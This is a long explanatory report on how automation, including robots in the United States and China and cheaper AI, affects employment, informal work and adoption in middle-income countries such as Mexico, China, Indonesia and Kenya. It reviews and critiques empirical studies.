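Faber finds that one more robot per thousand workers reduces growth in the employed share of the working-age population by 0.58 percentage points a decade. Average exposure was 0.30 robots per thousand workers, so the average area lost 0.17 points of growth a decade, or 0.43 over 25 years. Among about 62 million people of working age, that is about 270,000 jobs, a little over one for each robot installed in the United States. The employed share still rose by about 6.5 points over the period, so robots slowed the increase.

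The effect appears only after 2000, when American robot use grew quickly, and areas later exposed to these robots show no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990. The estimate also remains significant when Faber excludes any single industry, including car manufacturing.

The estimate is more sensitive to other changes in trade. Controlling for the North American Free Trade Agreement, Chinese competition and the spread of computers reduces it from 0.75 to 0.58. China joined the World Trade Organization just as the robot effect began, so any effect of Chinese competition that these controls miss could inflate the remaining estimate.

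The national total also assumes that areas without exposure neither gained nor lost jobs. Cheaper goods may have created some jobs throughout Mexico that a comparison between areas cannot detect.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, use a similar design but start from exports. They use tax records of exports by municipality, product and destination from 2004 to 2014, and also use European robots as the instrument. One more robot per thousand American workers reduces growth in an area's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. The actual increase averaged about half a robot, which implies a loss of about 3.3 percent. Exports per worker in the average area grew by 110 percent over the period. Brookings puts Mexico's total loss at about $5 billion in a decade when its exports to the United States rose from $155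 billion to $295 billion.

Only exports of intermediate and consumer goods fell. Exposed areas also imported more raw materials and intermediate goods from the United States, which suggests that American automation made inputs cheaper for some Mexican firms.

Artuc and colleagues find no clear average effect on wage employment, either overall or in manufacturing, but the effect on manufacturing varied by area. In areas where about 41 percent of jobs were easy for robots to do, which was the average share, one more robot per thousand American workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.11 percent of the population. Where the share was twice as high, the loss was 0.31 percent. Their estimates imply that areas where the share was below about 20 percent gained manufacturing jobs, perhaps because firms there could invest and adapt.

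| | Faber | Artuc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local areas | 1,805 | about 1,440 |
| Years | 1990–2015 | Exports 2004–2014, jobs 2000–2015 |
| Exposure depends on | Share of local jobs in each industry's export plants in 1990 | Each industry's share of local exports to the United States in 2004 |
| Effect on exports | Growth lower by about a fifth | Growth lower by about 3 percent |
| Effect on jobs | About 270,000 fewer | No clear effect on wage jobs |

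### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

The gap probably comes largely from how the studies measure exposure, since they cover similar years and both leave self-employment out of their main measure of jobs. Artuc and colleagues use the mix of an area's exports, regardless of how much it exports. A town with 50 export workers, all making car parts, is therefore as exposed as a border city with tens of thousands doing the same work. Faber's formula gives the city a much higher score because more of its jobs depend on exports. This makes his measure better suited to finding job losses, while theirs is better suited to studying changes in exports.

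Artuc and colleagues also had little chance of detecting a small effect. They calculate that they would need about 1,000 more local labor markets to detect an effect as small as the one they find for robots inside Mexico. Their employment equation also includes two measures of Mexican robot use, one of which closely follows exposure to American robots, so it is hard to separate the effects of Mexican and American robots. The two exposures are less closely related in Faber's data.

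Faber's evidence on exports is weaker than his evidence on jobs. He estimates that American robots reduced export growth by about $1,600 per worker in the average area, where exports actually grew by $8,200 per worker. But the effect disappears when he weights areas equally rather than by size, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero when he compares only areas that had maquiladoras. His data also don't record where exports went, whereas Artuc and colleagues could isolate sales to the United States.

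American robots almost certainly reduced Mexico's exports and probably eliminated some factory jobs. The 270,000 figure is best treated as a high estimate because it leaves out gains from lower prices and depends on the controls fully accounting for Chinese competition.

### Who lost work

The losses in Faber's data are larger for men than for women and largest for people whose education ended with primary school. Machine operators account for almost all of the losses, mostly in electronics, cars and other manufacturing.

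Operators lost about 470,000 jobs, and gains in other occupations offset about 200,000 of those losses. Employment rose among factory workers who work without machines, and slightly among shop workers, laborers and other service workers. The working-age population grew more slowly in exposed areas, either because people left or because fewer arrived. This result disappears when Faber allows each area its own trend, and Artuc and colleagues find no effect on migration.

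Compared with these workers, those exposed to generative AI in middle-income countries are more often women with secondary or higher education who work in offices. The Mexican results are therefore evidence that automation abroad can reduce employment at home, but not of who will lose work to AI.

### Colombia, Brazil and world trade

Kugler, Kugler, Ripani and Rodrigo (2020) apply the same approach to Colombia, using social security records. They find that employment and earnings did worse in areas more exposed to American robots. These records cover only formal jobs, so a worker who moves to an informal job disappears from them just as an unemployed one does. The study is strong evidence that Colombia lost formal jobs but weaker evidence that fewer people were working.

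According to Faber, Stemmler (2019) finds that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment in Brazil by reducing its exports of final goods. Brazil sells much less of its output to American factories than Mexico does, so the effect is not limited to countries that border the United States.

In a study of trade between many countries, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers find that when rich countries use more robots, they import more from developing countries. Across rich countries as a whole, the extra demand for inputs outweighs reshoring. The rich countries' own exports rise even more, so factories in poorer countries also face stronger competition. Faber points out that more robots in the United States, however, do not lead to more imports from developing countries. Because the United States is their main automating customer, Mexico, Colombia and Brazil may have fared worse than a supplier to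 Europe would.

There is little direct evidence of companies bringing production home. Surveys summarized by Artuc and colleagues suggest that about 4 percent of firms in several European countries moved some production back between 2010 and 2012, and that new offshoring was still much more common. Researchers at the OECD found no link between robots and offshoring over the whole period from 2000 to 2014, but from 2010 to 2014 offshoring grew more slowly where firms adopted robots, especially in labor-intensive industries. They also found no sign that robots led multinational companies to bring jobs or equipment home. Robots seem to have affected offshoring mainly by keeping new production from moving abroad, so forecasters who count only factories that close abroad and return home will miss most of the effect.

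The jobs that return to the United States are also usually not the assembly jobs lost in Mexico. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik (2020), in *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*, find that reshoring is associated with higher wages and employment for high-skilled workers but not for low-skilled ones.

The pressure that US robots put on workers in Mexico, Colombia and Brazil could also increase, since the Americas seem to have room to add more robots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (2026) puts robot density in the Americas at 131 per 10,000 employees in 2024, compared with 204 in Asia.

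### Informal work instead of unemployment

Informal work is work outside labor law and social insurance, including most self-employment in poorer countries. It makes up 15.9 percent of employment in high-income countries, 49.7 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 81.6 percent in lower-middle-income countries (OECD figures cited in Cruces, Amarante and Lotitto, 2024, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Labor Markets in Developing Countries*). Workers who lose a factory job in Germany can usually claim benefits while they look for another, but many in Mexico cannot, so they take whatever work they can find or create some by selling food or doing odd jobs.

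Informal work can hide job losses almost completely in the unemployment and total employment figures. In a hypothetical town, 300 people work for firms, 250 work informally for themselves and 20 are looking for work. A plant cuts 30 jobs because its American customer has automated, and all 30 workers start selling things in the street. Unemployment is still 20 and total employment is still 550, but the informal share of employment has risen from 45 to 51 percent. The 30 workers have lost health insurance and pension contributions, and probably income.

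The best evidence that displaced workers move into informal work comes from robots inside Mexico, which Artuc and colleagues studied alongside American ones. One more robot per thousand Mexican workers reduced the share of the population in wage jobs by 0.08 percentage points and raised the informal share of employment by 0.16 points, with no significant effect on total employment. High school graduates and young workers were the most affected, while college graduates were not affected. The effects are small, but a study of total employment alone would have missed them.

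The evidence that American robots pushed Mexicans into informal work is less clear. Faber's employment measure leaves out the self-employed, so some of the 270,000 lost jobs he estimates may reflect people who now work for themselves. If so, his figure overstates how many people stopped working but still measures a loss of wage jobs. Artuc and colleagues find no clear loss of wage jobs from American robots, so their results don't point to a shift into informal work.

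Countries with a lot of informal work therefore need different indicators of AI's effects from the ones economists use in rich countries. The number of people paying social security contributions would show a loss of formal jobs, as it did in Colombia. A household survey that asks about self-employment would show where those workers went.

### A model of cheaper AI and informal work

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, apply the idea to AI by simulating a typical Latin American economy in which half of all workers are informal. Formal firms use machinery, formal workers and imported AI to make goods that can be traded abroad. Informal firms use only labor and sell only at home. People can move freely between the two sectors, so both pay the same wage. The country borrows abroad at an interest rate that rises with its debt.

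Formal firms combine AI and workers as follows:

Z = [θM^ρ + (1−θ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

M is imported AI, L is formal labor and θ is the weight on AI, which the economists set at 0.1. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between AI and workers when one gets cheaper. If σ is 1.5 and AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.5 percent more AI per worker.

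When AI gets cheaper, formal firms replace some workers with it, more when σ is high, but they also expand, invest in machinery and hire. If formal firms need fewer workers on balance, the displaced workers move to informal work. Each extra informal worker adds less than the one before, so a 10 percent rise in informal employment reduces what an additional worker produces by about 3 percent. Higher spending on informal goods can offset this by raising their price.

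The economists simulate a 1 percent fall in the price of AI for two values of σ. When σ is 1.5, formal employment falls slightly and informal employment rises. When σ is 0.8, both rise, and wages and investment rise by much more.

Economists often use a σ of 1 as the dividing line between technology that replaces workers and technology that helps them. In this model, formal employment falls only when σ exceeds about 1.35, because firms' expansion makes up for moderate replacement. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if people can easily switch from informal to formal goods. If people tend to buy the two together, higher incomes raise demand for informal services so much that formal employment can fall even when AI helps workers.

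The results support the paper's main claim less well than its summary suggests. Informal employment rises in both cases, and by more when AI helps workers (σ = 0.8). Added up over 20 quarters, the rise in that case is 1.1 to 1.3 thousandths, compared with 0.9 for formal employment. Half of workers were informal at the start, so the economy becomes slightly more informal even then. The accounting of household income also conflicts with these results. It shows a loss of informal labor income when σ is 0.8, even though both the wage and informal employment rise.

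Because the model assumes equal wages, it also leaves out the most important harm. A worker who moves from a factory to a street stall would usually earn less and lose her insurance, but in the model her wage stays the same. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show who gains and who loses because the model has a single representative household. The model also has no unemployment, and its informal firms never use AI.

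Nobody has measured σ for AI in Latin America. The economists base their range of 0.8 to 1.6 on indirect evidence about which occupations AI affects. That range includes the threshold of 1.35, so the model cannot predict whether cheaper AI will create or destroy formal jobs in the region.

They also compare the simulated results for σ of 1.5 with ranges based on a study of software and local labor markets. The changes in informal employment and wages are within the ranges, but the fall in formal employment is only half the smallest value in its range. The comparison is a weak test because they rescaled the ranges to match the model's units and describe it as a check on rough size.

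The Mexican evidence on domestic robots partly fits the high-σ case. Wage jobs fell and informal work grew, but Artuc and colleagues found no significant change in wages, while the high-σ case predicts that wages rise. Robots may also be a poor guide to AI's effects, because AI could help formal workers more than assembly robots do.

Even if the model is right about AI that local firms buy, it leaves out AI that foreign customers use. In the model, formal firms can sell all they want at the world price, so they never lose contracts with foreign buyers. A country such as Mexico could lose export jobs, pushing people toward informal work, while local firms are also hiring less.

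### What a forecast based on domestic adoption would have missed

A 1990 forecast of Mexican employment based on Mexico's own use of robots would have missed up to 270,000 jobs lost to American robots. It would have predicted almost no effect, because Mexican factories had very few robots in the 1990s. Even by 2015, robots inside Mexico had no significant effect on employment in Faber's preferred estimate. The forecast would also have missed where the jobs were lost, since only 251 of the 1,805 areas had any exposure to American robots.

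The same forecast would have left out benefits from abroad, such as cheaper American materials and new manufacturing jobs in areas where robots could do little of the work. A forecaster who corrects only for the losses will be too pessimistic.

Economists could calculate this missing piece for AI with Faber's formula, which uses an area's share of jobs in each export industry, the growth of automation in the customer's country, and how much that customer buys from abroad. By replacing the robot data with data on AI use by industry, they could estimate how exposed a Mexican or Philippine city is to AI in American offices. Estimated exposure would be highest where many people work in office services for export, even if local firms used no AI.

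## Robots in China and Southeast Asia

American robots affected workers in Mexico whether or not Mexican factories bought any. Factories in middle-income countries also buy robots, but forecasters often expect them to buy late because replacing cheap labor saves little money. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2015 that robots would cut labor costs considerably less in developing countries than in rich ones.

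China doesn't fit that expectation well. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. India, with about as many people, installed almost 10,500.

### When a robot pays for itself

A firm gains by automating a job when the machine's yearly cost is below the wages it saves:

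price of the system × (yearly wear + interest) < hours of work saved a year × hourly labor cost

A robot costs roughly the same in Bangkok as in Boston, but replacing a worker with one saves less money in Bangkok because wages are lower.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, describes a typical installation that can be put into the formula. *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018) assumes that a complete robot system costs $250,000 and replaces two operators on each of two daily shifts, with a tenth of the labor still needed to run it. With eight-hour shifts, that saves about 7,200 hours of work a year. If the system lasts ten years and the firm pays 5 percent interest, it costs $37,500 a year, or 15 percent of its price.

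*The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chinese manufacturers paid about $3.30 an hour for labor in 2015. Manufacturing wages had grown by 9.7 percent a year after inflation, so the 2005 figure would have been about $1.31 in 2015 prices.

Robots also now cost much less than ITIF's $250,000. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations worldwide at $16.7 billion. If that is the value for 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), the average robot cost about $31,000. Brookings estimates that installation and maintenance can add as much as 150 percent of that price, which would bring the system to about $77,500, or $11,600 a year.

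| | $250,000 system (2018 assumption), $37,500 a year | $77,500 system (2024 average price), $11,600 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of 2005: $9,400 saved a year | Loses $28,100 | Loses $2,200 |
| Wages of 2015: $23,800 saved a year | Loses $13,700 | Gains $12,200 |

The robot pays for itself only at the later wage and the later price combined. The expensive system breaks even at a labor cost of about $5.20 an hour, and the cheap one at about $1.60. The two prices are not directly comparable, because $250,000 buys a large welding cell, while many $31,000 robots only move parts from one place to another. If the cheap system replaces one operator per shift instead of two, its break-even labor cost rises to about $3.20 an hour, almost exactly the Chinese labor cost in 2015.

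Chinese factories bought 380 robots in 2000, 15,000 in 2010 and 87,000 in 2016. Low wages delayed automation in China by a decade or so.

### How far China went past its wages

China had 339,970 robots in 2016 and 2,027,000 in 2024, according to Cheng and colleagues and IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The count is little help in judging whether China has more robots than its wages would predict, because China also has the world's largest manufacturing workforce. The usual measure is robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, but the published figure for China was badly wrong until 2026.

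IFR put China's density in 2023 at 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 295 in the United States. The blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by ameliakmichael, calculates that this figure implies only 37 million manufacturing workers, which matches a Chinese statistical category that leaves out private companies and rural firms. The 2023 census counted 105 million, which gives a density of 167. IFR has since revised its method, and its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives China 166 for 2024, compared with 307 for the United States, 1,220 for South Korea and 62 for Mexico. The revised average for Asia is 131, the same as for the Americas and far below the 204 that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* gave for Asia.

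The correction matters for ITIF's well-known claim that China has more robots than expected. ITIF predicts each country's robot density by dividing the world average density by the ratio of the country's payback time to the average payback time. South Korea's payback time was 15 months, 0.41 of the average, so with a world average of 85 robots per 10,000 workers, its predicted density was about 207, but its actual density was 710. On 2017 data, China's density was 153 percent above its prediction, and ITIF (2024) later put it at 12.5 times more than expected.

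Both figures used the inflated density. Dividing the later one by about 2.8, the size of the error, still leaves China with about five times as many robots as its wages predict. This estimate is rough because the correction also lowers the world average on which the prediction is based. The correction probably removes much of the 2017 surplus. Cheng and colleagues' figures for 2016 imply a density of only 33, so most of the gap between China's robot density and the level its wages predict must have developed after that year.

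ITIF's method is crude in other ways. It assumes, without any particular justification, that halving the payback time doubles the number of robots, and it ignores what a country makes. Even so, the spread among middle-income countries is too wide to be an artifact of the method. In 2017, Thailand was 159 percent above its predicted density and Mexico 16 percent above, while India was 66 percent below and Brazil 83 percent below. A forecast based on wages alone would have been far too low for Thailand and far too high for India and Brazil.

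### Aging, turnover and subsidies

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 1,115 manufacturers in two provinces, coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei, about their operations in 2015. Only 8.6 percent used robots, and use varied greatly by industry. More than 20 percent of firms had robots in Huizhou, an electronics city in Guangdong, while none did in Qianjiang, a garment and leather city in Hubei.

The economists then compared firms of similar size and capital per worker in the same industry and province. Two findings support the wage threshold. Firms with wages one standard deviation higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to use robots, a third of the average rate. Firms with voluntary turnover one standard deviation higher were 2.7 points more likely to use them. In a year, 31 percent of the workforce left voluntarily, and hourly wages don't include the cost of recruiting and training replacements.

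A shrinking supply of workers was behind both. China's working-age population grew by 17.7 million in 2003, but growth then slowed, and the population began to fall in 2015. Robot purchases rose sharply over the same years.

Government money also played a part, though how much is hard to establish. Guangdong announced programs worth $135 billion to $150 billion, figures that ITIF itself finds hard to believe, while Boston Consulting Group estimated around $6 billion. In the survey, only 15 percent of the firms with robots had received a subsidy for them, and state-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to use robots. But firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party spent more on robots, though not on other machinery, which suggests that official enthusiasm influenced firms' decisions by means other than lowering the cost of robots.

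A subsidy lowers the price of a robot, and so the wage at which buying it breaks even. At 2015 wages, the $250,000 system would have broken even if the government had paid about 37 percent of the price. Since most of the surveyed firms bought robots without such help, wages and turnover look like the larger causes up to 2015. But the survey covers two provinces at one point in time, so it can't show that either one caused the purchases. It also predates the years when China's robot adoption most exceeded what its wages would predict.

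Chinese-owned firms made 37,800 robots in 2017. In 2025 they installed 195,000 in China, a 55 percent share of the domestic market, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). ITIF notes that Chinese robots are usually cheaper than Western ones. If Chinese firms export at similar prices, the threshold falls for Thailand and Brazil too. Foreign investment can also bring robots into a country. IFR thinks Chinese carmakers investing in Brazil are the most likely reason that the car industry there tripled its robot purchases in 2025.

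### What happened to workers in Chinese cities

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, used a national household survey to follow 7,098 non-farm wage workers from 2010 to 2016. Their measure of a city's exposure works like Faber's for Mexico, but it counts robots in China's own factories, weighted by each industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000. Because the survey covered the same people every two years, they could track changes for each worker as local exposure rose. Like Faber, they used robot adoption in Europe as the instrument.

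A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots reduced the chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent. Higher unemployment accounted for most of the drop. For people who kept their jobs, hourly earnings fell by 7.8 percent and monthly hours rose by 8 percent, so yearly earnings hardly changed.

The losses fell mainly on workers with a middle school education or less, whose employment dropped by 7.2 points. Workers with at least three years of college saw no significant effect. Losses were larger for men than for women, and for workers over 45 than for younger ones, similar to the pattern in Mexico.

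The employment result is the stronger of the two. It holds when Giuntella and colleagues leave out the car or electronics industry and when they allow for trade and foreign investment. The earnings result covers only 2010 to 2014, relies on recalled earnings, and comes from a sample in which robot use in Europe tracks robot use in China much less closely. When only the first and last years are compared, hourly earnings fall by 3.4 percent.

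Both results show that cities with more robots did worse than other cities, not that robots shrank Chinese manufacturing as a whole. According to Cheng and colleagues, manufacturing employment rose from 62 million in 2005 to 103 million in 2016.

Workers' responses depended on their age. Participation in technical training rose by 4.2 points among those aged 16 to 24 and not at all among those over 45, some of whom retired early instead. Few people moved away. *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2023) also describes household results from an earlier draft. Families in exposed cities kept up their spending and savings by borrowing about 10 percent more. They had slightly fewer children and spent about 10 percent more time on their children's education. Borrowing can help a family cope with a temporary loss of income, but the study ends too early to show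 whether the loss was temporary.

Cheng and colleagues found in their interviews that employers and workers were not nervous about robots, and that involuntary departures were no more common at firms that used them. Robots could still have reduced employment, because when nearly a third of the staff leaves every year, a factory can shrink without dismissing anyone. The people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired. Officials in the city of Dongguan also said that over 75 percent of firms in a robot subsidy program had kept or increased their staff, but the program's records show 71,000 fewer jobs.

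### Indonesia: more robots and more jobs

Indonesian factories imported about 350 robots a year until 2009 and nearly 3,000 in 2015. *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country* (Calì and Presidente, 2021) studies 22,288 manufacturing plants and the areas around them between 2008 and 2015.

The study had no data on which plants owned robots. It estimated each plant's exposure by multiplying the number of robots its industry imported per thousand workers by the share of the plant's workers with secondary education, because those workers most often held the jobs that robots can do. A car-parts plant where 80 percent of workers had been to secondary school would therefore have twice the estimated exposure of one where 40 percent had.

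Plants more exposed to robots had lower costs, exported more and took on more workers. Employment also rose in the surrounding area. Plants that automated bought more from local suppliers, which then hired more workers, and service and construction firms hired more too. But labor's share of the value that plants produced fell, and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widened.

The study's weakness is that it measures robots indirectly. In a modernizing industry, plants with better-educated workers might have grown faster even without robots. Calì and Presidente show that their measure closely tracks plants' spending on machinery, and they control for changes over time that could bias the results, but they can't fully rule out this possibility.

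The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a later period and more countries. It estimates that between 2018 and 2022 robots created formal jobs for about 2 million skilled workers in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam, and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers. The net effect is positive, but a displaced machine operator is unlikely to get one of the new jobs.

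### Why the results differ

In *Robots For Economic Development*, a later version of their paper, Calì and Presidente attribute the job gains to the stage of adoption, because the returns to robots diminish as a firm adds more. A firm puts its first robots where they raise output or quality most. Its costs fall sharply, it sells more, and it needs more people for the tasks robots don't do. Later robots go to tasks where they are only slightly cheaper than a worker, so they displace about as many people but bring a much smaller gain.

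Subsidies would speed up this shift by leading firms to buy robots that would otherwise be unprofitable. This could partly explain why Chinese workers did worse, but only a small share of firms had subsidies in 2015, which limits how much subsidies can explain.

Stage of adoption probably matters, but it doesn't separate China and Indonesia as clearly as the theory requires. China was also at an early stage, with about 33 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2016, the last year of the employment study, and Indonesia's most automated industries had reached the robot use of advanced economies by 2015.

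Exports may explain more of the difference between Indonesia and China. Indonesian plants sold more abroad as their costs fell, and when lower prices increase sales enough, employment can rise alongside productivity. China already made a large share of the world's manufactured goods, so its factories had less room to take sales from foreign competitors, and a city that gained orders may often have taken them from another Chinese city. Giuntella and colleagues found the same results after controlling for each city's trade, but that adjustment would not capture competition for customers within China.

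The studies also measure employment differently. Calì and Presidente count the jobs in an area of Indonesia, whoever fills them, while Giuntella and colleagues follow individual people in China who were first interviewed in 2010. If a factory buys robots, lets a 50-year-old welder go and later hires a young technician from the countryside, the Indonesian method records no job loss and the Chinese method records one. This explains only part of the difference in results, because Giuntella and colleagues found similar effects when they included farm workers and all age groups. Still, a forecast of total employment and a forecast of what happens to today's workers can have opposite signs and both be correct.

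Better-educated workers kept or gained ground and less educated workers fell behind in all three sets of results: China, Indonesia and the five-country estimate. Less educated workers make up a larger share of the workforce in middle-income countries than in the United States, so an American estimate of the average effect will tend to understate how many people lose.

### If AI can control the machine

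Most forecasts of AI's effects treat manual work as safe. The World Bank's scenario in which AI learns routine physical work is an exception.

Textiles, furniture, paper and ceramics together had only 1.3 percent of the world's manufacturing robots in 2015, though industries like these employ many workers in poorer countries. Conventional robots are unsuited to much of this work because engineers have to program each movement for parts that always arrive in the same position. That method works for car bodies and circuit boards, but shirts and sofa cushions change shape when a gripper touches them. Software that recognizes a part and calculates how to hold it could let robots do such tasks.

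IFR expects AI, machine vision and easier programming to lower the cost of setting up ordinary robots. If installation and maintenance fell from 150 to 40 percent of the robot's price, the $77,500 system would cost about $43,400, and its break-even labor cost would drop from $1.60 to about 90 cents an hour. That is less than Chinese manufacturers paid for labor in 2005. Low wages would then protect far fewer workers from being replaced, provided the cheaper system still did the work of four operators.

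In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, although OpenAI did not build it mainly to control robots.

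A success rate is only one input to the threshold. On a line that handles a part every 30 seconds, a 4 percent failure rate means about 38 failures in an eight-hour shift that someone has to notice and fix. The cost of doing so is small if one attendant can watch ten robots, but the factory saves nothing if each robot needs its own attendant. The firm also has to know what the robot costs, how fast it works compared with a person and how long it runs between repairs. The simulation can't measure any of this, because simulated joints don't wear out, and the Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept on the lines of a rich-country carmaker. A manager in Thailand or India would compare the robot with much lower wages, and neither test shows that it would be the better choice there.

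Robot makers expect steady growth. Their trade body, IFR, forecasts that worldwide installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, about 7 percent a year. According to IFR's list of trends, reported in Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*, humanoids still have to prove their efficiency in real workplaces.

If the change comes early to any middle-income country, that country will probably be China, which has the suppliers, the car and electronics factories, and a shrinking workforce. Its five-year plan to 2030 also steers AI research toward robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A ten-year forecast for China that assumes manual work is safe is therefore hard to defend. The assumption may hold for most of that period in India, where robot use was well below what even its low wages predicted, but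 this depends as much on the robots' price as on their abilities.

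## Mobile money and AI chatbots as cases of leapfrogging

Factories have to buy machines to automate, so low wages can delay automation for years, but a person with a smartphone can start using a chatbot the same day. This gives some reason to hope that middle-income countries will adopt AI as fast as the United States, which economists assume when they apply American forecasts abroad. There is a precedent in leapfrogging, where a country adopts a new technology without first building the older one it replaces.

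AI arrived quickly in middle-income countries, but people and firms there use it much less than those in rich countries. Most technologies of the past century spread in the same way, including some of the best examples of leapfrogging.

### What Kenya, India and Brazil skipped

Many poorer countries never ran telephone lines to most homes. Mobile phones reached those homes instead, because one mast serves a whole district. Phone companies then used the same network to move money.

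Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits her phone account. She can then send the money by text message to someone in another town, who collects the cash from an agent there. Neither needs a bank account. By the mid-2010s, Kenya had about 110,000 agents and 2,700 cash machines, and 96 percent of households included an M-Pesa user. *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?*, from CGAP, a research partnership on finance for poor people, credits much of this success to the agents.

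Kenya therefore skipped bank branches and cash machines, but it still needed phones and a large network of people to handle cash. In South Africa, the phone companies Vodacom and MTN closed their mobile money services. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, cite widespread bank accounts and high operating costs among the reasons. A country gains less from leapfrogging when most people already have the older technology.

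India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets people pay from one bank account to another by phone, often by scanning a printed code. Millions of small shops began taking digital payments without buying a card terminal. But UPI users need bank accounts, and the share of Indian adults who had one rose from about a third in 2011 to about four-fifths in 2017, largely because the government pushed banks to open free accounts.

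Pix, which Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020, works similarly. Most Brazilian adults already had bank accounts and many had cards, so Pix skipped less than M-Pesa did. It spread quickly partly because the central bank required large banks to offer it and made it free for individuals.

VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023) describes a trial in which a phone company recruited mobile money agents in a randomly chosen half of 658 rural areas in northern Uganda. Use of mobile money didn't rise, and the conditions it relies on were largely missing. Only 28 percent of households owned a phone, compared with 69 percent in an earlier Kenyan study, and few had relatives sending them money. When asked why they didn't use the service, 44 percent said they had too little money.

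The trial is a weak test of the agents because the company placed one in only 35 percent of the chosen areas. Researchers had better results when they did more than supply the service. In Bangladesh, training migrants' families to use mobile money raised remittances and reduced poverty. In Mozambique, combining agents with community demonstrations and payments for opening accounts raised savings and spending.

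Few countries have matched Kenya's use of mobile money. Worldwide, people had opened 411 million mobile money accounts by the end of 2015, but only 134 million were active over a 90-day period. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) still describes use as mostly limited outside the successful countries.

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

Suri and Jack estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty. Their estimate became the most widely quoted evidence that a leapfrogging technology can make people richer.

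They surveyed Kenyan households five times between 2008 and 2014 and counted how many agents opened within a kilometer of each household between 2008 and 2010. They then compared households that gained many agents with households that gained few in the same small administrative area, which had about 3,000 households on average. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because better-off people might sign up first.

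The effects were largest in households headed by women. Among these, households that gained six nearby agents consumed about 18.5 percent more per person in 2014 than those that gained none. Their rate of extreme poverty (less than $1.25 a day per person) was 9.2 percentage points lower. The average rate for the whole sample was 43 percent. Women near new agents were also more likely to leave farming for trade, and savings rose.

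Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the estimate. They argue that:

- Many of the new businesses must have failed, since about 46 percent of small Kenyan firms close within a year.
- New traders took customers from existing ones.
- M-Pesa made it easier to borrow and gamble, and debt rose.
- Much of the profit went to foreign shareholders.
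- The study had no control group, and agents probably opened where people were already better off.

The criticism about business failures is weaker than it looks, because Suri and Jack measured household consumption, including that of households whose businesses had closed. They also compared households that gained many agents with those that gained few, and found that early agent openings were unrelated to how well off the areas had been before.

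The point about customers is stronger. If a trader near an agent wins customers from one farther away, the first trader's household gains and the second's loses, and the comparison counts the whole difference as a benefit of M-Pesa. Borrowing could have a similar effect, since it raises consumption now and lowers it later.

Suri and Jack's own results raise another doubt. When they measure consumption growth from 2008 to 2014 instead of the 2014 level, the average household near new agents did no better than others, and only households headed by women did. They also lost track of 35 percent of households outside Nairobi, although their poverty results hold up when they correct for this. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* points out that their study is observational but makes causal claims.

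M-Pesa very probably helped families cope with bad times. Jack and Suri's earlier work found this, and 3ie, which funds and checks impact evaluations, confirmed it by repeating the analysis. M-Pesa probably also raised the living standards of many households headed by women. The estimate that it lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty is much less certain.

There is even less evidence on productivity. Bateman and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Beck and colleagues, in which M-Pesa added as much as 0.5 percent a year to Kenya's total factor productivity by making it easier for firms to buy from suppliers on credit. An effect of that size would be in the middle of the range of AI forecasts for rich countries, but the estimate comes from a single model.

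### Arrival and intensity of use

Economists distinguish two ways a country can be behind in a technology. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses it after it arrives, adjusted for income.

Suppose inventors develop a machine in 1980. Country A starts using it in 1985 and country B in 1995, so their lags are 5 and 15 years. If B's use follows the same path as A's, ten years behind, the lag is the only difference between them. If B's use settles at half of A's even after allowing for its lower income, B's intensity is 50 percent of A's, and the gap won't close with time.

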